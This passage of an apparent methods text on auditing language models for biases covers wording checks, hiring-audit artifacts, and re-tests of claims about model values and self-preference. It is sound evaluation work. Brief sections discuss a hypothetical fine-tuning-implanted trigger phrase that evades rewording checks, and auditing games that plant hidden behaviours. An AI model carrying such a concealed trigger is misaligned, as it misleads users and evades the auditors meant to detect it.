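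Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported effect of wording comes from how researchers score the replies. Awuni and colleagues cite this paper among those showing that phrasing can interact with rigid parsing or answer matching. Suppose a program counts a reply only if it begins with the name of a city. If one wording leads the model to reply "Tallinn" and another leads it to reply "I would choose Tallinn", the program drops the second reply, and the count changes although the choice is the same.

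A tester can check for this problem by reading the rejected replies or by having a second model classify all of them. Unreadable replies do not explain the strongest results above. Mistral's multiple-choice answers were valid but still contradicted one another on 14 propositions, and the program could read all 48 of Qwen's replies to both Twi wordings.

### Building a rewording set

Before rewording a question, the tester has to decide what must stay the same. For the Lisbon question, that could be the two cities, the purpose of starting a company, and the request to name the better one. "Lisbon or Tallinn: which is the better place to set up a business?" keeps all three. "Where should I register my company, Lisbon or Tallinn?" is more about paperwork and tax, so a different answer would be reasonable.

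Who writes the versions affects how varied they are. The changes in the political test were very small, which makes it easy to see what caused a shift but covers only a narrow range of wordings. Using several language models, as Huang and colleagues did, takes little effort and adds variety. But they asked each model to make the prompt "clear and suitable for language models", which probably produced tidier prompts than ordinary users write. Röttger and colleagues recommend tests that resemble how people use a model in a particular application. For a business adviser, that means starting from real customers' questions. Whoever writes the versions should not know which city the tester suspects, since knowing could influence the phrasing.

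Someone other than the writer has to check that the versions are equivalent. Awuni and colleagues had two native speakers of each language independently review 36 message templates. The reviewers agreed on whether to accept or revise 29 of them, and for 23 they arrived at the same final text. In Yoruba they agreed on only two of six. They disagreed about grammar and natural phrasing, and also about how certain a message sounded, which was what the experiment was meant to vary. The team settled these disagreements before collecting the models' answers.

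In a small audit, two readers could compare each reworded question with the original and judge whether a sensible person might answer them differently. The tester should remove doubtful versions before seeing any answers, because removing them later makes it possible to select the desired result. It also helps to try each wording on a question with a known answer, such as which of two cities is further north. If the model gets this wrong with only one wording, that wording may be confusing.

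The answers from one wording are not independent of one another, so the tester first calculates the share of Tallinn answers for each wording and then treats those shares as the data. With k wordings and a standard deviation s between their shares, a 95% interval for the average is

average share ± t × s/√k

where t comes from Student's t-distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. If s is 20 percentage points, the margins are as follows.

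| Number of wordings | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 3 | ±50 points |
| 5 | ±25 points |
| 10 | ±14 points |
| 20 | ±9 points |
| 50 | ±6 points |

Six wordings can be enough to show which city a model leans towards. If each wording were equally likely to favour either city, all six would favour the same one 3.1% of the time. With five wordings, this would happen 6.3% of the time, so six is the smallest set that can give a significant result at the 5% level when each wording counts as one vote. Finding wordings that reverse the leaning takes a larger set. If a fifth of all acceptable wordings reversed it, a set of ten would miss all of them 11% of the time, and it would take fourteen to bring that below 5%.

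These calculations treat the wordings as a random sample, but nobody can draw at random from all possible wordings. The interval applies to the kind of wording the writers tend to produce, and ten versions by one person are likely to be similar. A report should include each wording and its result, since an average of 50% could mean that the model has no preference or that half the wordings gave 90% and the other half 10%.

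### When a reworded question is a different question

Rewording checks can miss a real bias. Suppose the documents used for fine-tuning praised Tallinn whenever the phrase "start a company" appeared, and the model learned to respond to that phrase alone. If only two of twenty wordings contained the phrase, the average would be close to an even split, and the tester would dismiss a bias that affects every customer who uses it.

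The objection is sound, but a leaning that appears in only one wording is weak evidence of such a trigger. Qwen's answers in the Twi test changed almost completely with a paraphrase, and nothing in the study suggests that anyone had trained the model to react to the original message. To separate the two explanations, the tester can put wordings with and without the phrase to both the fine-tuned model and the reference model. Suppose the shares of Tallinn answers are these:

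| Model | With "start a company" | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | 88% | 52% |
| Reference | 55% | 50% |

The phrase raises the share by 36 points in the fine-tuned model and by 5 in the reference model. Fine-tuning may have added the 31-point difference. If the reference model had also gone from about 50% to 85%, the phrase would favour Tallinn in both models. The test needs several wordings in each column so that the result does not depend on some other feature of a single sentence. It also needs fresh draws, because the tester chose the phrase after seeing that it produced a high count.

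A failed rewording check should lower the tester's confidence in a lead, but not to zero. In the earlier example of 1,000 suspected biases, 46 leads passed both a first test and a replication, and about 13 of them were real. Suppose that 11 of the 13 are broad biases and two depend on a narrow trigger. Suppose also that 90% of the broad biases pass the check, along with 10% of the narrow ones and 10% of the artifacts. About 75% of the leads that pass would then be real, up from 28%. About 9% of those that fail would also be real, and most of those real leads would be narrow biases. Whether a failed lead deserves more work depends on how much harm the behaviour could do.

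A tester who keeps a lead after a failed check also has to narrow the claim. Röttger and colleagues advise researchers to make local claims about a model's opinions, tied to the setting they tested, instead of global ones. "The model favours Tallinn" would become "the model favours Tallinn when the question contains the words 'start a company'". New prompts containing those words could then disprove the narrower claim. Otherwise, the tester could explain away every failed check by suggesting a trigger that the new wordings had missed.

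## Audits of decisions about people

In a correspondence audit, a tester submits the same application several times and changes only a demographic cue, usually the applicant's name. If the outcomes differ consistently, the cue is the likely cause. Social scientists first used the method on employers. In a well-known 2004 experiment, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements with fictitious résumés under names such as Emily and Greg or Lakisha and Jamal.

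To audit a language model, the tester puts an application into a prompt and asks for a decision. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) told fourteen models to act as a hiring manager and say "yes" or "no" to a telephone interview. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of applications. The racial gap reversed between older and newer models, perhaps because developers changed how they train models after pretraining. Two audits can therefore disagree because one tested older models than the other.

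### Opposite findings from similar audits

The age of the models does not explain every disagreement. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) compared eight earlier audits. Two found that models favoured women or ethnic minorities, four found the opposite, and two had mixed results. One of the mixed studies tested GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-70B. Both models preferred women when choosing from a set of job candidates, but gave women lower salaries when setting pay for one person at a time.

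Lukk suspected that the format of the question caused much of the disagreement, and tested this with requests for help with medical bills, rent or education. Fourteen models handled the requests in three ways: they rated one request from 1 to 5, ranked several, or divided $10,000 among several. Because a name can suggest more than race or gender, Lukk chose names that people had rated similarly for how competent and hard-working they sounded.

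When the models rated single requests, Black claimants scored 0.09 points higher than White claimants, Hispanic claimants 0.06 higher and Asian claimants 0.05 higher. In the rankings, Asian claimants came 0.067 places behind White claimants and Hispanic claimants 0.044 places behind, though the interval for Hispanic claimants just included zero. Black claimants showed no clear disadvantage. The evidence for a reversal is therefore clearest for Asian claimants, and all the differences are small.

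The difference between transparent and disguised prompts was larger when models divided money. In transparent prompts, the requests were identical apart from the names, and the typical model gave everyone the same amount every time. In disguised prompts, the requests also described different situations, and equal splits fell to 2% when race varied and 28% when gender varied. The average gap between White claimants and other groups, ignoring its direction, rose from $36 to $121.

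Part of that rise could be noise. The models gave more varied amounts in disguised prompts, and gaps in opposite directions don't cancel out when the researcher counts only their size. A null control, with equally varied requests but names from only one group, could have measured this noise, but Lukk's design did not include one.

### Three formats on the same applications

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, included that control when they tested whether Lukk's reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They combined twelve profiles in each field with forty names. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, rated each profile from 1 to 5 and separately made a yes-or-no decision. The models also ranked groups of four applications, with ties allowed. In all, they answered 40,726 requests.

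For hiring, the differences between Black and White applicants were as follows. Positive numbers favour Black applicants.

| Format | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Rating from 1 to 5 | +0.047 points | +0.002 to +0.092 |
| Yes-or-no decision | −0.2 percentage points | −0.5 to +0.2 |
| Ranking of four, enlarged sample | +0.008 places | −0.044 to +0.060 |

The researchers had planned 36 comparisons of Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants with White applicants, and of women with men, across three fields and three formats. None remained significant after they controlled the false discovery rate. The rating advantage is about half the size of Lukk's and in the same direction, so a small real effect remains possible. When two of the models could reason before answering, their combined advantage fell from 0.075 points to 0.009.

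An effect can exist even when a result is not significant, so Vohra and Ravikiran used an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out an effect of a size chosen beforehand. For the rankings, they chose 0.067 places, the largest disadvantage in Lukk's study. After they enlarged the hiring sample, the data ruled out any disadvantage for Black applicants greater than 0.052 places. But Lukk found the 0.067 disadvantage for Asian claimants and none for Black claimants, so this bound does not directly test the original finding. The lending and triage samples were too small to rule out an effect of 0.067 places.

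To check that their method could find a bias, the researchers planted disparities of known size in the triage rankings. They measured a disparity of 0.50 standard deviations as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19. They could not distinguish disparities of 0.10 and 0.05 from zero, and the effects in dispute are about that size.

Being listed first also raised an applicant's ranking by 0.11 places (95% interval 0.03 to 0.18). This advantage was 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect on the rankings. Position may matter more than any demographic cue in these rankings, but the interval for the difference runs from −0.167 to +0.057, so the experiment does not establish this.

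### Ties between identical applications

When four applications differed only in the race suggested by the name, all five models always ranked them equally. The models may have recognised a test of racial bias and hidden their preferences. Lukk considered this explanation for the equal splits, partly because the models rarely split money equally when the requests differed in the cause of the hardship.

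However, the cause of a hardship is relevant to who should receive help, so it makes a poor comparison. Vohra and Ravikiran used an irrelevant detail instead, such as a hobby, and the models again tied every group. The ties were therefore not specific to race. They may be correct answers, since the prompt allowed equal ranks for applications of equal priority.

In a separate session, the researchers showed each model a request it had received and asked what the request was for. When the models had to choose from a list that included "a test of fairness or demographic bias", they chose that answer for 70% of the disguised racial comparisons and 74% of the control groups, in which all the names came from the same demographic group. When the models answered in their own words, the figures were 2% and 5%. The similar rate for the control groups showed that the list of answers had produced most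 of the apparent awareness.

### A reversal caused by unequal applications

Vohra and Ravikiran also reworded the rating instruction for part of the hiring test. One new wording seemed to reverse the result, with an estimated gap of 0.32 points against Black applicants and an interval that excluded zero by a wide margin.

The cause was a mistake in how the researchers had assigned names to applications. In the main experiment, every application appeared under every name. In the smaller test, each application appeared under only some of the names, and the weaker applications received Black names more often. When the researchers looked at the same pairings of names and applications with the old wording, they found similar gaps.

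| Instruction | Black names | White names | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording, same applications | 2.96 | 3.39 | −0.43 |
| First new wording | 3.01 | 3.43 | −0.42 |

Vohra and Ravikiran use the term "composition artifact" for a difference between groups that arises because the groups contain different applications. Suppose a model gives a strong application 4 points and a weak one 3, whatever the name. If three-quarters of the White names go on the strong application and three-quarters of the Black names go on the weak one, the averages are 3.75 and 3.25. The model would appear to favour White names by half a point even though it ignored the names.

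When the researchers compared ratings of the same applications, the new wording changed the racial gap by only 0.01 points. They then repeated the test with every group assigned equally to every application, and the gap was +0.01. More draws would not have revealed the mistake. A tester can find such errors by checking the average quality of each group's applications in every part of the test, including any added later as checks.

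### What happens when the model may not answer "equal"

In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) directly tested the effect of forbidding ties. They wrote 620 résumés with a section on community activities and interests. Most of these sections suggested an Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese background, and some were neutral. Nine open-weight models compared each résumé with the same résumé without the section, in both orders, for a total of 1,240 pairs per model.

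When ties were allowed, seven of the nine models declared a tie in at least 94% of pairs. When ties were not allowed, the models mostly chose whichever résumé came first. They also tended to choose the résumé with the extra section. They chose résumés with a neutral section 64.8% of the time, and those suggesting one of the five backgrounds between 58.8% and 63.4% of the time.

Chen and Xiao also compared the other backgrounds with the Anglo one. With ties forbidden, this produced a selection-rate ratio of 0.39. The usual definition is

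selection-rate ratio = share of one group selected / share of the comparison group selected

A ratio of 1 means equal rates. US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, so 0.39 looks severe. Chen and Xiao do not state their exact formula. If the ratio compares wins in head-to-head choices, 0.39 means the Anglo résumé won about 72% of the time. The disparity disappeared when ties were allowed again.

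Forcing a model to choose between nearly equal candidates can produce such a ratio. Suppose a model compares 100 pairs and clearly prefers one candidate in only four, favouring each group twice. It would call the other 96 ties. When it has to choose, it picks the first résumé in 52 of them and the slightly fuller one in the other 44. Each group comes first equally often, but the fuller résumé always belongs to the Anglo applicant.

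| Reason for the choice | Anglo applicant | Other applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Clear preference | 2 | 2 |
| Listed first | 26 | 26 |
| Slightly fuller text | 44 | 0 |
| Total | 72 | 28 |

The ratio is 28/72, or 0.39, although the clear preferences are evenly split. Position alone cannot create this gap, because the pairs appear in both orders. The gap requires a tie-breaker that consistently favours one group. At temperature zero, which Chen and Xiao used, even a very weak tie-breaker can produce it.

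The tie-breaker could also be the applicant's background. The models identified the group every time when the cues were explicit, so they could detect it. Chen and Xiao call the 0.39 spurious, partly because the neutral section beat all five backgrounds, including the Anglo one. The forced comparisons with the shorter résumé also show only small differences between backgrounds, with the lowest rate 0.93 times the highest. This makes a strong ethnic preference less likely, but doesn't rule out a weak one that appears only when a model has to choose between two groups.

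### Ties can hide information too

A model that gives two responses the same score may still be able to identify the better one. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 scored written responses and gave equal scores in 3,662 pairs where the study's reference measure rated one response higher. When asked to compare the two directly, it chose one in 97.9% of these pairs, and 78.5% of its choices were right. The direct question still allowed a tie, so GPT-5 was not forced to choose.

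The way a tester counts ties also affects the ratio. If 96 of 100 pairs are ties and the other four split three to one, dropping the ties gives a ratio of 0.33. Counting each tie as half a win for each side gives 49/51, or 0.96. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found that people comparing chatbots also declare more ties when the chatbots are closely matched. Dropping ties then makes a small difference look larger and easier to detect than it is. A report should give the number of wins for each side and the number of ties, so readers can calculate the ratio either way.

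### Gender and position in the same choices

*Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (Rozado, 2026; first released in 2025) reports a test of 22 models on 700 job descriptions from 70 professions. For each description, the models saw two résumés, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, and had to say which candidate was better qualified. Rozado then swapped the names and asked again. The models chose the woman in 56.9% of about 30,700 decisions and the first-listed candidate in 63.5%.

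Swapping the names put each gender first equally often, so name order does not explain the overall preference for women. Based on the two percentages, models chose the woman about 70% of the time when she came first and 43% when she came second. An audit that always listed the man first would have found a preference for men.

Rozado also replaced the names with "Candidate A" and "Candidate B". When each label stood for men and women equally often, the models' choices split evenly between men and women, which suggests that the names had caused the gender gap. With the names, all 22 models favoured women, so the gap is a base-rate preference.

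The gap was much smaller when the models scored each résumé separately from 1 to 10. Women scored 0.09 standard deviations higher overall, and no single model showed a significant difference. But the preference can appear without a forced choice. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) had five models score sixty Japanese-format résumés under men's and women's names. Women scored 0.162 points higher on a ten-point scale, and removing the names eliminated nearly all the difference.

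The preference might reflect a general tendency to pick women's names. Rozado's follow-up, *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (2026), partly tests this. Twenty models chose women in 56.4% of decisions with a favourable outcome, such as a promotion, but in 48.7% of those with an unfavourable outcome, such as a layoff. If the models had a general preference for women's names, they would have chosen women more often for layoffs too. The evidence supports a modest tendency to favour women in these choices, though its size depends on the task.

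### A model's disposition and an employer's procedure

A disparity that appears only under forced choice can still do harm. An employer with one interview slot and two applicants can't accept a tie. If its software makes a model choose, the rejected applicant loses the interview whether the cause was a name, a place in the list or a shorter paragraph about hobbies. Near-ties are also common at the end of hiring, when the remaining candidates are often similar.

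This objection is right about the harm, but it concerns a different claim. Saying that a model is disposed to favour a group means that it does so across reasonable ways of asking. A claim about a deployed procedure covers only one combination of model, prompt, answer format, order and rule for ties. Chen and Xiao's ratio of 0.39 is weak evidence that the models prefer Anglo applicants in general, but much stronger evidence against a procedure that forces the same models to choose between similar résumés.

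Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties in all their rankings, and they accept that part of Lukk's reversal may depend on forcing an order. Their reassuring results therefore cannot be assumed to hold for an employer's system that forbids ties. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) tests the same qualifications in six decision interfaces.

Psychologists who study people similarly hold that a measure predicts behaviour better when it is as specific as the behaviour, and Morehouse and colleagues apply this rule to language models. In one study of a workplace dispute about hair discrimination, people's attitudes to Afrocentric hair predicted their judgements better than their general attitudes to Black people did. An employer should likewise test a model with the prompt, format and kinds of application that its own system uses.

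The remedy depends on the cause. Rozado recommends averaging repeated decisions over random orders to even out the advantage of being listed first. Averaging would not have removed the preference for women, or the 0.39 if Chen and Xiao's comparisons used both orders. Hiding names helps when the name is the cue, but Chen and Xiao's models could still infer applicants' backgrounds from their activities. An employer that lets the model return ties can settle them by lot or pass them to a person, so that an irrelevant detail does not decide who gets the interview.

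## Re-tests of published claims about model preferences

The hiring audits showed that a weak tie-breaker can look like a strong preference when a model is not allowed to call two candidates equal. Broader claims about what language models value face the same problem, and researchers have re-tested several of them.

### Exchange rates between lives

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o valued lives in the United States well below lives in China, and lives in China below lives in Pakistan. They asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving ten people in one country or twenty in another from a terminal illness, and converted the choices into "exchange rates" between lives.

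The first step gives each outcome a utility, a number for how strongly the model favours it. In the Thurstone model, which the researchers used, the utility of outcome x varies from choice to choice around an average μ(x), with standard deviation σ(x). The probability that the model chooses x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ[(μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²)]

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The second step fits a curve for each country,

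U(N) = a ln N + b

where N is the number of lives, b is the utility of one life, and a measures how fast utility rises with the number. The exchange rate is the number of lives in country 2 that has the same utility as one life in country 1. If a is the same for both countries,

exchange rate = exp[(b₁ − b₂)/a]

A high exchange rate can reflect insensitivity to numbers as much as a strong preference between countries. Suppose a model has a slight preference and 60% of the time chooses one life in country 1 over one life in country 2. If both standard deviations are 1, b₁ and b₂ differ by 0.36. With an a of 1, one life in country 1 is then worth 1.4 lives in country 2, but with an a of 0.3 it is worth 3.3. A model with an a of 0.3 barely responds to numbers and would choose ten lives over one in the same country only 69% of the time.

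The order of the options can have the same effect. If country 1 always came first, and the model had no preference but chose the first option 60% of the time, the fitted rate would again be 3.3. Mazeika and colleagues averaged the answers over both orders, which brings the rate in this example back to one. Using both orders also answers the objection that forced choice leaves no room for indifference, since, as Mazeika has argued, a model with no preference can express neutrality by choosing the same letter each time. But balanced answers do not prove indifference. Won and colleagues showed that a position lock also produces them.

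### What the re-tests changed

Khan and colleagues had GPT-4o compare lives from different countries on a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint and a four-point scale without one. GPT-4o valued lives in all the countries equally on the five-point scale, but its answers on the four-point scale produced a ranking of countries.

This result weakens the claim that GPT-4o considers some lives more valuable, but it doesn't show that the ranking was noise. GPT-4o could have split its forced answers evenly between countries but did not, so something about the countries was breaking the ties. GPT-4o may also have given neutral answers because developers train models to treat nationalities equally. A model trained this way could say all lives are equal when asked and still favour one country when it has to choose.

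A critic who re-ran the published code questioned what the prompt measured. The prompt had the model choose which of two observations implied a better state of the world, without stating that only one group could be saved. The critic argued that news of an American recovering from malaria is partly bad, because malaria is rare in the United States and a case might mean an outbreak. When the critic stated explicitly that the outcomes were mutually exclusive, the gaps between countries shrank sharply. Mazeika replied that the prompts mentioned only "terminal illness", which exists everywhere, and that the team had also tried adding "who would otherwise die". The critic answered that the published chart seemed to come from the version without those words, and they did not resolve the disagreement.

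Mazeika and the critic also disagreed about how noisy the results were. The critic sent GPT-4o-mini an identical choice between money and a human life several times. The probabilities favoured the money by about 60% to 40% on some attempts and the life by about 90% to 10% on others. Mazeika found a probability above 95% for the life and reported nearly identical exchange rates across full runs. Some fitted utilities were still in an implausible order, with $10 above $10,000. Mazeika attributed this to sampling only about 2n ln n pairs for n outcomes, which for 100 outcomes is about 920 of the 4,950 possible pairs. Asking about every pair often put the sums of money in the right order.

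Later work gives some support to the ranking of countries. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to new comparisons, and one of its rankings of lives by country has Kenya, Ethiopia and the Democratic Republic of Congo at the top. But it used a similar method, so it could share the same artifacts. The size of the exchange rates is less secure, because in experiments by Trhlik and colleagues, making the question part of a writing task changed the ratios between outcomes' values much more than the order of the outcomes.

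*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* mainly tested whether the utilities affect how well a model works. Judges compared pieces of work without knowing which one was paired with the outcome the model rated higher, and the main result was null. The average utility gap between outcomes was 2.18, large enough for an effect to be plausible. However, 54% of the 8,400 comparisons were ties, so the judging may have been too coarse to detect a small effect.

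### Choosing between tasks

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, which documents the model's testing, reported that the model strongly avoided harmful tasks and had weaker preferences for free choice and for easier tasks. An independent re-test gave GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 ten of the card's tasks and two neutral options, "Do nothing" and "Do anything you like".

The models answered in two formats. In one they wrote freely, and a second model recorded which task they had chosen, if any. In the other, the software accepted only one of the two tasks. Five prompt templates reduced the influence of any single wording. The re-test converted the choices into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model:

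P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rᵢ − rⱼ)))

where rᵢ is the rating of task i and "Do nothing" has a rating of zero. A task with a rating of 1 would beat "Do nothing" 73% of the time.

Each task's rating had the same sign in both models and both formats, but its size often depended on the format. Refusals caused some of these differences. When both tasks were harmful, the models often declined to choose in free text, which left little data for rating harmful tasks against each other. But for some tasks the confidence intervals from the two formats did not overlap, so missing data cannot explain all of the differences.

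The signs were likely to agree because the ten tasks were the five that Opus 4 had liked most and the five it had liked least. The most-liked tasks include designing a water filter, and the least-liked include engineering a lethal virus. Any model trained to refuse dangerous requests should separate the two groups. The re-test is good evidence for that base-rate preference, but it provides little evidence about finer preferences, such as between a poem and an art installation.

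Another test used sequences of two tasks. If the ratings measured something like value, a sequence's rating should be close to the sum of the two tasks' ratings. Sequence ratings rose with that sum, but Haiku rated "Do nothing" below many single tasks and above sequences of those tasks. Haiku may prefer less work, or the format may have produced this result, since the test used only the forced-choice version.

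### Stated values and chosen actions

Economists distinguish the preferences people state from those their choices reveal, and the two often differ. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) tested how the available answers affect this difference in 24 models. For stated preferences, the models compared sixteen values, such as privacy and truthfulness, in pairs. For revealed preferences, they chose between two actions in 3,000 dilemmas. Each choice counted as a win for the values behind the chosen action and a loss for those behind the other.

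Both parts had a forced version and an expanded one, which also allowed "equal" and "it depends". The researchers left these neutral answers out of the rankings. They then compared the stated and revealed rankings with Spearman's correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

where d is the difference between a value's two ranks and n is the number of values. A ρ of 1 means identical rankings, and unrelated rankings average zero.

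When only the stated part allowed neutral answers, the correlation rose in most models. For the largest Llama 3.1 model, it rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. With sixteen values, the typical difference between a value's two ranks therefore fell from about 5.8 places to 3.6. Mahajan and colleagues conclude that forced answers had mixed weak preferences with strong ones, and that removing the weak ones produced a ranking closer to the models' choices.

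When both halves of the test allowed neutral answers, the correlation between values and actions fell to around zero or below for many models. This doesn't mean that their actions contradicted their values, because some models gave neutral answers to nearly every dilemma. A model that does so 99% of the time leaves about thirty decisions from which to rank sixteen values. Allowing neutral answers can therefore make models look more or less consistent, depending on which half of the test allows them.

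The answer format may also have affected how often neutral answers were chosen. "Equal" was always option C and "it depends" always option D, so a bias towards either letter would be counted as neutrality. Varying the position of the neutral options would test this.

Mahajan and colleagues used temperature zero and argue that their rankings therefore "reflect genuine model propensities rather than artifacts of generation noise". But the effects of order, label and wording also repeat on every run at temperature zero, so a stable ranking can still contain artifacts.

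*JEV versus LLMs* (2026), a set of political-science replications, measured repeatability and order effects separately. Repeating 493 identical comparisons gave the same winner 98.6% of the time. Reversing the order of the two statements changed the winner in 8.8% of pairs in one study and 8.5% in another. In the second study, the changes went in both directions, so the average position bias was almost zero and would not have revealed them. Order had little effect on the overall result, though, and in the first study the scores from the two orders had a correlation of 0.982. Rankings built from many comparisons can therefore be reliable even when order effects make a single pair misleading.

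Mahajan and colleagues' other tests give little reason to think that the stated rankings guide the models' choices. When the researchers put a model's stated ranking into its system prompt and told it to follow that order, the match with its choices rarely improved, and in Claude models it got worse. They also report that more capable models showed a closer match (ρ = 0.58, p = 0.02, sixteen models), but this was one of six correlations they calculated and would not pass a Bonferroni correction.

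### A preference that follows the assigned identity

In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) found an effect that held up much better. They gave a model eight positive words, such as "love", and eight negative ones, such as "war", and asked it to write one of two model names after each. When the names were GPT and Gemini, GPT-4o on its public website gave the self-favouring answer 98% of the time, putting "GPT" after positive words and "Gemini" after negative ones.

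The first re-test did not reproduce the result. Through OpenAI's programming interface, with 240 requests per comparison, GPT-4o gave the self-favouring answer only 53% of the time against Gemini and 51% against Claude, which on its own would have made the original result look like a fluke. The researchers noticed that the website's system prompt apparently identifies the model as ChatGPT, while the programming interface adds no such statement. They then assigned identities themselves, telling each model either its true name or its rival's.

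Let n be the model's preference for its real name whatever identity it has, and s the pull of the assigned identity. A simple description of the results is

share with true identity = ½ + n + s

share with false identity = ½ + n − s

GPT-4o favoured the name GPT over Gemini in 94.3% of its answers when told it was ChatGPT, and in 0.2% when told it was Gemini. So s is 0.47 and n is −0.03, and nearly all of the preference followed the assigned identity. Gemini 2.0 Flash favoured Gemini over GPT in 98.9% of its answers when told it was Gemini, and in 55.6% when told it was ChatGPT, so s is 0.22 and n is 0.27. It seems to favour the name Gemini as well as the identity it is given. The split between s and n is approximate, because shares near 0% or 100% can't go much lower or higher.

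Lehr and colleagues ran eight further studies, four on each model, with a total of 3,840 requests. In these they changed the instructions or the words. The table shows the share of answers that favoured the model's real name.

| Version | GPT-4o, true identity | GPT-4o, false identity | Gemini, true identity | Gemini, false identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.3% | 0.2% | 98.9% | 55.6% |
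| First rewording | 92.3% | 0.1% | 98.0% | 43.4% |
| Second rewording | 96.5% | 0.0% | 92.2% | 45.3% |
| Third rewording | 84.6% | 0.0% | 86.7% | 44.8% |
| New words, such as "accurate" and "unreliable" | 99.4% | 0.0% | 97.5% | 29.2% |

This is stronger evidence than a re-run of the original prompt, which would reproduce any artifact of its wording. The word task stays the same while the assigned identity changes. A fixed bias towards the name "GPT", or towards whichever name comes first, would be present under both identities, so it could not reverse the answers. The reversal also appears with new instructions and words, so it doesn't depend on one phrase or one list. However, the rewordings were mild, and every version used the same kind of word-matching task.

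The reported effect sizes need to be interpreted with care. They are given as Cohen's d, which here is the distance from an even split divided by the standard deviation between requests. One comparison has a d of −46.6, far beyond anything in human psychology, mainly because GPT-4o gave almost the same answer every time. In three of the table's cells, the answers were identical in all 240 requests, so the standard deviation is zero and d is undefined.

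Role-play is the main rival explanation, since a model told that it is ChatGPT may be playing that role. Lehr and colleagues added instructions to be neutral, which left Gemini's preference unchanged and reduced GPT-4o's only slightly. They also replaced the names with pronouns and gave the models no identity. GPT-4o then matched "I", "me" and "myself" with positive words 99.9% of the time, and Gemini 78% of the time. These results count against simple role-play. But human writing may also link "me" with good things, and a model could have learned that association without having any attitude to itself.

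The effect also appeared in simulated decisions, which are closer to how people use models. Models rated job candidates who had praised one model and criticised another, and products that ran on one of the two models. In 20 of 24 tests, they gave significantly higher ratings to the option that matched their assigned identity, though the differences were often less than a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. Gemini, when told its true identity, still rated a medical chatbot running on Claude as safer than one running on Gemini.

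The word-matching result also held in models from four other families, so it is a base-rate preference. An auditor would need to give the fine-tuned model and its reference model the same identity statement, because comparison with a reference model that lacks one could make an ordinary preference look new.

### How alike open-ended answers are

The study *Artificial Hivemind* found that different models give similar replies. In its best-known example, 25 models were asked for a metaphor about time, and their answers supposedly formed two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, collected 9,000 new metaphors, fifty from each of fifteen models on each of twelve topics. They also re-analysed 2,150 of the original study's answers about time, from 43 models.

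The answers clustered around one comparison, a river, rather than two. A language model labelled what each metaphor compared time to. Rivers appeared in 80.5% of the 750 new answers about time and in 90.2% of the original ones. Weaving appeared in 13.6% of the new answers and 3.3% of the original ones, and it was not the second most common comparison in either set. The remaining answers contained many rarer ideas. Answers about time were also among the least varied across the twelve topics, so this example made models look more alike than most of the other topics would have.

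How varied the rarer ideas look depends on a few models that offered several metaphors in one reply. Schaeffer and colleagues calculated an effective number of ideas,

effective number = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of idea i. Two equally common ideas give a value of 2. The new answers about time scored 6.23, but only 1.86 after the researchers removed the 132 replies that listed several metaphors and the one that asserted nothing. The re-analysis therefore corrects the description of two clusters without showing that models are diverse.

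The wider claim of similarity held up in a weaker form. The original study represented each answer as a list of numbers and counted two answers as similar if their cosine similarity, a standard measure of closeness, exceeded 0.8. Its baseline was pairs of answers to different prompts, which typically scored about 0.11. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that this comparison is too easy, because any two sensible answers to the same prompt will share a subject and much of their vocabulary. They instead compared answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, which typically scored 0.70 to 0.72. Of the original study's same-prompt pairs, 61.2% passed the 0.8 threshold, about two to three times the share of different-idea pairs that passed it.

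The original study also concluded that developers would have to change how they train models, because a sampling method meant to increase variety had helped little. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five other prompts, chosen in advance, including one that asked the model to avoid clichés. All five prompts raised most of the numerical measures of variety. Among answers that the labelling model could classify, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% with the most effective prompts. However, the effective number of ideas rose only from about 3.3 to 4.0, which was not significant, and many more answers became impossible to classify. Prompting can therefore change the measured variety, but it may not produce more ideas.

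The original prompt asked for a metaphor "involving" time and the researchers' prompt asked for one "about" time, so they also checked whether the wording affected the results. Developers had withdrawn two of the fifteen models by then, so the check compared 650 answers per wording from the other thirteen. One clustering method found ten clusters with either wording. Another found thirteen with "about" and eight with "involving", and overall variety was slightly higher with "involving". Neither wording produced two clusters, but the check covered only one topic and did not repeat the analysis of what each answer compared time to.

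Neither study has a usable human baseline. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so human writers might also choose rivers most of the time. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot, but did not use the submissions because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

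## Audits in which the right answer is known

Researchers could not check the conclusions of any of the re-tests against a known answer, because nobody knows GPT-4o's actual preferences between countries. They can create a known answer by training a behaviour into a model, and then ask other people to find it. In these auditing games, the investigators don't know which behaviour their colleagues implanted or, in some games, whether they implanted one at all.

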